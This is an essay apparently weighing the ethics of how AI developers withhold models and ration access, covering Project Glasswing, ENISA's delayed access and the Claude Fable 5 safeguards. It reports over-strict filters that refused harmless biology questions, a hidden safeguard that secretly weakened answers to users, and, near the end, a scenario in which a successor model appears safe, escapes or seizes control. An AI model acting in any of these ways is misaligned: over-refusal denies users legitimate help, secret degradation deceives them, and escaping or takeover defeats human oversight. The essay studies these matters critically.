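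When several groups can each publish a model, the release date depends on whichever group is least worried. GPT-2 is a small example. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced it. Hugging Face and the Grover team were still withholding their largest versions, and Leahy had decided not to publish his, but two students at Brown published theirs without needing anyone's agreement. The episode does not show that the students were wrong, since OpenAI later found no strong evidence of misuse.

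### "Someone else will do it"

By the same arithmetic, a developer that correctly judges the danger and withholds on its own still faces a 34 percent chance that at least one of the other four will release. If one of them ignores the danger, withholding only delays the harm until that company is ready.

A rival's readiness to release a dangerous capability does not excuse a developer that decides it might as well do so itself, just as a second assassin standing by does not excuse the one who fires.

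How much harm a developer adds by releasing a model depends on whether a rival has already published an equally good one or only might. In the earlier invented case, release would lead to 30 extra shutdowns in a year. If the rival's model is already public, the developer's release adds almost nothing. If there is an even chance that the rival will publish in six months, and otherwise not that year, withholding prevents either 15 shutdowns or 30, an average of 22.5. That is three-quarters of the original danger, which the developer can hardly dismiss.

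Developers also influence what their rivals do. If five companies each release a model because they expect the others to, each can say afterwards that another company would have done it anyway, though perhaps none would have gone first. When the Grover team published its largest model in September 2019, one reason it gave was that other large models were already public. Hugging Face, by contrast, had said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. A developer that expects a rival to release should therefore ask whether the rival is waiting to see what the developer does.

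Sometimes the prediction will be correct, and others will publish an equally good model only a few months after the developer withholds its own. The delay may have been worthwhile if defenders used it. But once criminals can use the other model, the developer can no longer cite them as a reason to refuse the hospital's maintainer, who may have no way to run that model herself.

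## Who gets access, and what the people left out are owed

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous for the public but safe for some people to use has to decide who gets access. The people it turns away don't have the model, as would be true if nobody had it, but they may still be in a different position because others have it.

Suppose criminals attack ten of a country's 100 hospitals each year and choose only easy targets, so each hospital faces a 10 percent risk. The developer gives its model to 50 hospitals, which become too hard to break into. If the criminals attack the other 50 instead, the risk there rises to 20 percent. If half of the diverted attacks never happen, it rises to 15 percent. Either way, patients in the excluded hospitals are in more danger than before. Under Unruh's condition, which applies the stricter standard to behaviour that raises someone's risk, the developer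 needs a stronger justification than if it had given the model to nobody.

People without access can also end up better off because others have it. Many of the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June 2026 maintain software that others rely on, and a repair protects everyone who installs it. Competitors gain less from each other's access. If two firms sell software to hospitals and only one has the model, the other may lose customers even though its product has not got worse. Nozick's proviso does not protect a seller from competition. But this seller would have lost customers partly because the model's developer picked its rival, and it can reasonably ask how the developer chose.

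### Fairness as proportion

The philosopher John Broome's account of fairness in *Fairness* (1990) helps to answer such complaints. Broome separates claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. A person has a claim to a good if others owe it to her in particular. A sick nurse may have a claim to a medicine because she needs it. She would also treat other patients once she recovered, which is another reason to give it to her but does not strengthen her claim. For Broome, fairness concerns only claims and requires people to satisfy them in proportion to their strength. When a good cannot be divided, a lottery can at least give people with equal claims an equal chance of receiving it.

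Other reasons can outweigh fairness. In one of Broome's examples, someone has to go on a mission that will probably kill them. One candidate has talents that make the mission more likely to succeed but would not help her survive. Broome thinks that sending her may be right but is unfair to her, because her claim to be spared is as strong as anyone's.

On this account, an applicant can complain of unfairness only if she had a claim to begin with. The duty to rescue can create one, so if two hospitals are in equal danger and the developer protects only one for no good reason, it treats the other unfairly. A firm that merely wants to write code faster has no such claim and can complain only about what it loses to its rivals. Giving the model to nobody would be perfectly fair in Broome's sense, because all claims would be equally unsatisfied, but it would leave both hospitals unprotected. Fairness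 is therefore not a good reason to shelve a model that could protect some people.

Lotteries are rarer than this account would suggest. Suppose 40 maintainers have equally strong claims, but the developer has only enough staff to vet ten. A draw would give each a 25 percent chance. If the developer instead takes the ten its employees happen to know, the other 30 have good reason to complain.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

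When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it acknowledged that its first group of roughly 50 partners had not represented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware well. The new members came from more than 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It planned to add more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers next. The programme still reached only a tiny share of those who, by Anthropic's estimate, would need such tools.

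Counting the people an attack could affect is a sensible way to prevent a lot of damage while giving access to few users, but it is less good at measuring the strength of people's claims to protection. A payment company can say that it applies on behalf of its customers, who do have such claims, but adding up many weak claims can hide a few strong ones. An attack on the company might inconvenience 100 million people for a day, while an attack on a hospital might kill four patients, each of whom has a far stronger claim than any cardholder. Need also depends on what an applicant could do without the model. The hospital's maintainer has nobody to help her, while a large bank has its own security department, so by this measure she ranks above most banks.

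Trustworthiness matters for a different reason. Other people have a claim not to be exposed to theft or misuse of the model, and their claim can outweigh the applicant's. Being trustworthy does not strengthen anyone's own claim to protection. In practice, developers judge trustworthiness by what they can check. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and it considers signs of good governance and safety, including biosafety. A careful researcher who works alone has no institution to vouch for her. It may be right to refuse her if checking her would take too much work, but like Broome's talented candidate, she is made worse off by a decision that benefits others. The developer should then look for an easier way to help her, such as running her requests under supervision.

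Being able to pay for access doesn't show that someone needs it or can be trusted with it. Anthropic charges at least $8 for every million tokens, or word fragments, that Mythos 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes. At those prices, a scan that read a billion tokens and wrote 100 million would cost $12,000, which a bank could easily pay but a volunteer could not. A developer may fairly charge for the use of its computers, but if price decides who gets protection, the people with the strongest claims to it will often go without. Subsidies help. The $35 million in credits that Anthropic announced for open-source security would pay for about 2,900 such scans if recipients spent all the credits on them.

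### The European agency's wait

Nationality is harder to defend as a ground for selection, and it directly affected the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The EU had sought access to Mythos since April 2026, and European Commission officials eventually travelled to San Francisco to negotiate, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with ENISA and members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, while OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model.

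On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains that the two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access. The US directive then barred foreigners from access. After the government lifted those restrictions on June 30, Mythos 5 was at first restored only to approved American organisations. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA began testing Mythos 5, for defensive use only, but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider said the UK AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, also lacked Mythos 5.1.

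ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a different claim to access than a software maintainer does. It advises governments and companies on threats, and it cannot judge a model's risks well without testing the model. Anthropic had a good reason to settle the security terms first, because thieves would value an agency's access as much as a company's, wherever the agency is based.

A company with customers in many countries can't justify favoring Americans the way their government can, by saying that it owes more to the citizens who elect and fund it. A better argument is that American courts can punish American users who break the rules, but an allied government could agree to enforce the rules against its own users. Excluding foreign defenders also harms Americans, since hospitals on both sides of the Atlantic run some of the same software. The Commission and ENISA are now planning a European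 scheme for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The scheme might spare later applicants a similar wait.

### A proposal with three tiers

A standing rule could replace such negotiations. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that access should narrow as systems become more capable and dangerous. Tier 1 is for learning. Developers limit what these systems can do, and anyone may use them anonymously or download the weights. Tier 2 is for research and development, where users increasingly have to identify themselves as capability rises. Tier 3 covers systems at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations may use. The provider keeps the weights private, logs what these organisations do, and can cut off their access.

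A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use together with its safety record. The system goes in the highest tier that any of these four measures indicates, so a fairly ordinary model that can act for long periods without supervision may be placed in Tier 3. Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to certify the tiers.

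The independent body is the best part of the proposal, because it takes the decision away from companies that profit from it. However, the four measures all describe the system, and the hardest questions about fairness are about the applicants. For Tier 3, Toh and Jain mention legitimate need, organisational responsibility, safeguards and the consequences of misuse, but give no rule for choosing between a bank and a hospital that both qualify.

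Toh and Jain's formula is also one-sided. It expresses the breadth of access as a number X, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system), and requires that X not exceed a limit B. The limit falls as capability, autonomy and possible consequences rise, and increases with demonstrated safety. A regulator could satisfy this condition by setting X at 0 for every system. Toh and Jain warn against locking down systems that pose little risk, but their formula allows it.

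The measure of consequences also mixes up the danger of malfunction with the danger of misuse. Any system offered for operational use in aviation goes into Tier 3, and that would include a modest program for scheduling aircraft maintenance. The risk that people could die if the program malfunctions is a reason to test it thoroughly, but a poor reason to restrict who can get it, because a criminal could do little with it. None of the measures depends on whether people can already get a comparable system elsewhere.

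Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands. They hope that a broad Tier 2 and access for vetted researchers and auditors will limit this. But their tiers apply to users downstream of the developer, so a company could use its own Tier 3 system while an independent body decided who else could use it.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Developers also restrict access by type of request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it gave the model safeguards against four kinds of request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes three of them, which cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). If a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, detected one of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a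 notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and admitted that it had made the classifiers strict enough to catch some harmless requests.

The fourth safeguard applied to people developing advanced AI, for example by building the systems that train large models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserved Anthropic's original description. Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with this work itself, but less well, and the intervention would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic could alter the user's request, adjust the model's internal activity while it worked, or use a lightly retrained version. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

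Protests began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that a company could covertly take away the best tools for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that laboratories exaggerate danger to justify monopoly. Safety experts who usually side with Anthropic objected too. On June 10, the company apologised and said it would also send these requests to Opus 4.8, with a notice each time.

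The critics complained that the safeguards blocked harmless work, that one safeguard served Anthropic's own interests, and that Anthropic had hidden that safeguard. Any one of these complaints can apply to a restriction without the others.

### Harmless work

The first complaint was true. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes Fable 5 refusing a user's request to be told about mitochondria. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher, could not get it to respond even to "hello", and suspected that biological topics in his chat history were the cause. The problem also appeared in Anthropic's own tests, where 20.9 percent of Fable 5's reported attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical coding tasks, triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8.

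Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because making the filter precise first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a respectable defence. Biologists were no worse off than they would have been during a delay, since they could still use Opus 4.8, and everyone else got the new model sooner. But biologists bore most of the burden of the early release, so Anthropic owed them a quick correction to the filter.

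How many harmless requests a filter may catch depends on how serious the danger is. Suppose users ask 100,000 questions about biology, five of them from someone planning an attack. A crude filter diverts them all, while a better one diverts 15,000 but misses one of the five. The crude filter may be justified if that one answer would help that person make a weapon they could not otherwise make, but diverting a question about mitochondria that any textbook answers does nothing to prevent an attack.

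On August 7, Anthropic reported that it had reduced biology fallbacks, in which a question is passed to a weaker model, by about 85 percent in its tests. That is roughly the difference between these two invented filters. Fable 5 still fell back on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their research. Anthropic later reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 blocked 60 percent fewer harmless requests. By late November, life scientists could also apply for fewer restrictions through an Anthropic programme.

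### Self-interest

Some critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business, and a more precise filter would not have satisfied them. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an AI start-up, said Anthropic seemed to trust nobody but itself to do AI research, according to Futurism. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the safeguard enforced a commercial rule as well as a safety policy.

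Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The reason may be good even though it suits the company. One test is whether Anthropic would follow it against its own interests. If the danger comes from the overall pace of AI development, Anthropic's own use of the model adds to that danger. If it comes from careless developers, a careful competitor should be able to qualify for access, as a careful hospital can. The launch announcement planned vetted access for security teams and biologists but not for competing AI developers.

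A company may also refuse to help its rivals simply because they are rivals. Unless it dominates the market, it usually has the right to do so, and it can say that this is the reason. Presenting the refusal as purely a safety measure would do more damage because, as Ball worried, people who notice the commercial motive will be slower to believe the next warning about a real danger.

### Why concealment is a separate wrong

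Now suppose the restriction on AI development was entirely justified. Anthropic would still have had to answer for hiding it.

A shopkeeper who is asked the way to a competing shop may decline to answer, since he is only failing to help and the traveller can ask someone else. He may not send her down the wrong road, because she would then walk a mile for nothing as a result of what he said. A developer that secretly weakens its model's answers is doing something between refusing and misleading. An engineer who relies on a weakened answer may spend weeks on a bad design, partly because of it. In Foot's terms, the developer may have helped to start the sequence that led to the loss, whereas an open refusal would at most have allowed it. The comparison is imperfect, since Fable 5's answers might have been less useful without being false. But the engineer would still have believed that she was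 getting the model's best work, and paid for it, when she could have gone to a rival or done the work herself.

Anthropic warned in a 319-page document that the model might weaken some answers, but users cannot tell from that warning which answers are weakened. A hidden safeguard harms the innocent people it catches by mistake, and they have no way to find out. It also affects people it never catches, because anyone working on AI who gets a weak answer has to wonder whether the safeguard caused it. Outside researchers who test the model cannot be sure whether their results reflect the model or the safeguard.

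The company did have a practical reason for secrecy, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer people by mistake. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false alarms. The change therefore made the first complaint somewhat worse, but it was still worth making, because people who know they have been wrongly blocked can rephrase the question, complain or go elsewhere. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

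It is not always wrong for a developer to restrict a model's answers without telling the user. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has little reason to complain of being misled if a notice would help him get around the filter. But an engineer building a competing model has done nothing to lose her claim to an honest answer.

### The developer as favoured user

Anthropic's researchers kept using the model that it would not let others use for AI development. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group fast.ai, thought this was the opposite of safe because it would let the leading laboratory pull further ahead. He proposed instead that the laboratory with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and that everyone else have access (Fortune, 2026). He claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That doesn't follow, because a rival could use the model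 to build a better one. His proposal would reduce the leader's advantage, but it might not slow progress at the frontier.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes blog post written about four months after Anthropic's staff first got Mythos, makes a fuller argument about internal deployment. It considers how an AI system might seize control, either for its own goals or on behalf of a few people. In one scenario, a company uses a model internally to help build a more capable one, then releases the successor, which takes over if it can and is inclined to. The post argues that safety checks on the successor come too late, even though the catastrophe happens after release. By then, the model that did the research has shaped its successor's goals, and competition will push the company to release it. The successor may also be skilled enough to appear safe, or to escape.

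Delaying public release also widens the gap between a company's models and those available to everyone else. Outside safety researchers then study weaker models, the public and most officials do not see what is coming, and a few people hold more power. The post argues that limited programmes such as Project Glasswing miss most of the benefits of full release. It therefore advises against delaying release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. A footnote adds that companies should release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for their own research.

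Public release also gives the model to criminals and terrorists. According to the post, delay probably does reduce misuse in the short term, but its effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, and in the long run it is probably harmful, partly because society would be less prepared for each jump in capability. The post also describes the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low.

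Much depends on that last judgment, and the post offers little evidence for it. At about the same time, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers seeking chemical or biological weapons. Also, a wave of hospital shutdowns might fall well short of a catastrophe but still justify waiting a few months.

The author calls the recommendation tentative and says they could easily change their mind. They think the biggest downside of release is plausibly that it would speed up AI research at other companies, though safeguards like the one on Fable 5 might reduce this effect. They also concede that delaying release could be a first step towards delaying internal use.

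The more a model speeds up research, the more its internal use concentrates power. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, and that it had seen no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. If that was right, the advantage from this model was limited. But the company was judging its own model, and it has since built more capable ones. The post's argument is strongest for a model that greatly speeds up research and that outsiders do not know about.

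A developer that leaves a model unused can say that it left everyone as they were, but it can't say this about all the effects of a model it uses itself. Suppose the developer in the hospital case starts selling hospital software and uses the withheld model to make its product more secure than the maintainer's. It still only allowed the criminals' attack on the hospital, but it actively took the maintainer's customers with the help of a tool it denied her. If its internal model broke into another company's computers, having withheld the model from the public would be no defense. Whether withholding counts as inaction therefore has to be decided separately for each harm.

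A developer also weakens its argument that nobody can safely have a model when it uses the model itself. It may have good grounds for this exception, since it can supervise its staff closely and keep the weights on its own computers. But the weights also stay there when a vetted outsider uses hosted access, and the developer is the only user whose access nobody else reviews. Someone with no stake in the result should check whether the developer meets the conditions it sets for others, including those on what the model may be used for.

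### Four conditions for a fair procedure

Reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to weigh a hospital's need against a bank's reach. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, faced a similar disagreement over which treatments health insurers should pay for. In *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002), they argued that people who cannot agree on principles for rationing can still accept a decision if the procedure is fair. They set four conditions for a fair procedure. The decision and the reasons for it must be public. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to challenge a decision, and its makers must revise it if better evidence appears. Finally, someone must enforce the other three conditions.

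Daniels and Sabin's conditions fit a developer less exactly than an insurer, because an insurer spends money that its members have pooled, while a developer offers access to something it built. The conditions therefore apply less strongly to a developer when applicants have good substitutes, and more strongly when it decides which hospitals and power stations get protection that nobody else can offer.

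Current programmes meet the publicity condition better than the others. Anthropic published its general grounds for expanding Project Glasswing, and Fable 5 now notifies users when a safeguard has intervened. The condition requires companies to publish only their grounds, so they can keep their methods of checking secret if they worry that public criteria help impostors. Applicants still don't get reasons for individual decisions. The announcement of the June expansion, for example, does not explain why one hospital software company got in and a similar one did not.

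Most of the published grounds for deciding who gets access are relevant. A rejected maintainer could accept that the developer gave priority to software whose failure would hurt more people, or that she had not met the security requirements. But she could not be expected to accept being rejected because of her nationality, or because the developer was planning a competing product.

The weakest part of the access process is appeals. The June announcement mentions no way to contest a rejection, and Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 explains where security teams and life scientists can apply but not what they can do if the company refuses them. So far people have obtained changes mainly by protesting in public. AI researchers with large followings took about a day to get a promise that the hidden safeguard would end, while biologists waited two months for a better filter. Part of the difference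 is technical, since adding a notice is easier than retraining a classifier. But someone who maintains software for one hospital has no following, and will seldom get a response if the process depends on publicity. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is fairer than waiting for an invitation, because applicants at least get the developer to consider their case.

Nobody outside the companies enforces any of this. The US government has decided who may not have a model, and for a time which American organisations could, but those decisions do not oblige a developer to treat the remaining applicants fairly. The independent body that Toh and Jain propose could impose that duty, although their paper gives rejected applicants no appeal either. It could not hear hundreds of thousands of cases in full, but it could begin with applicants who face serious danger and have no adequate substitute. It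 would have to move much faster than the negotiations over ENISA's access did. Criminals may find the flaw in the hospital's software while the maintainer waits for an answer, so the developer should offer to scan her code in the meantime.
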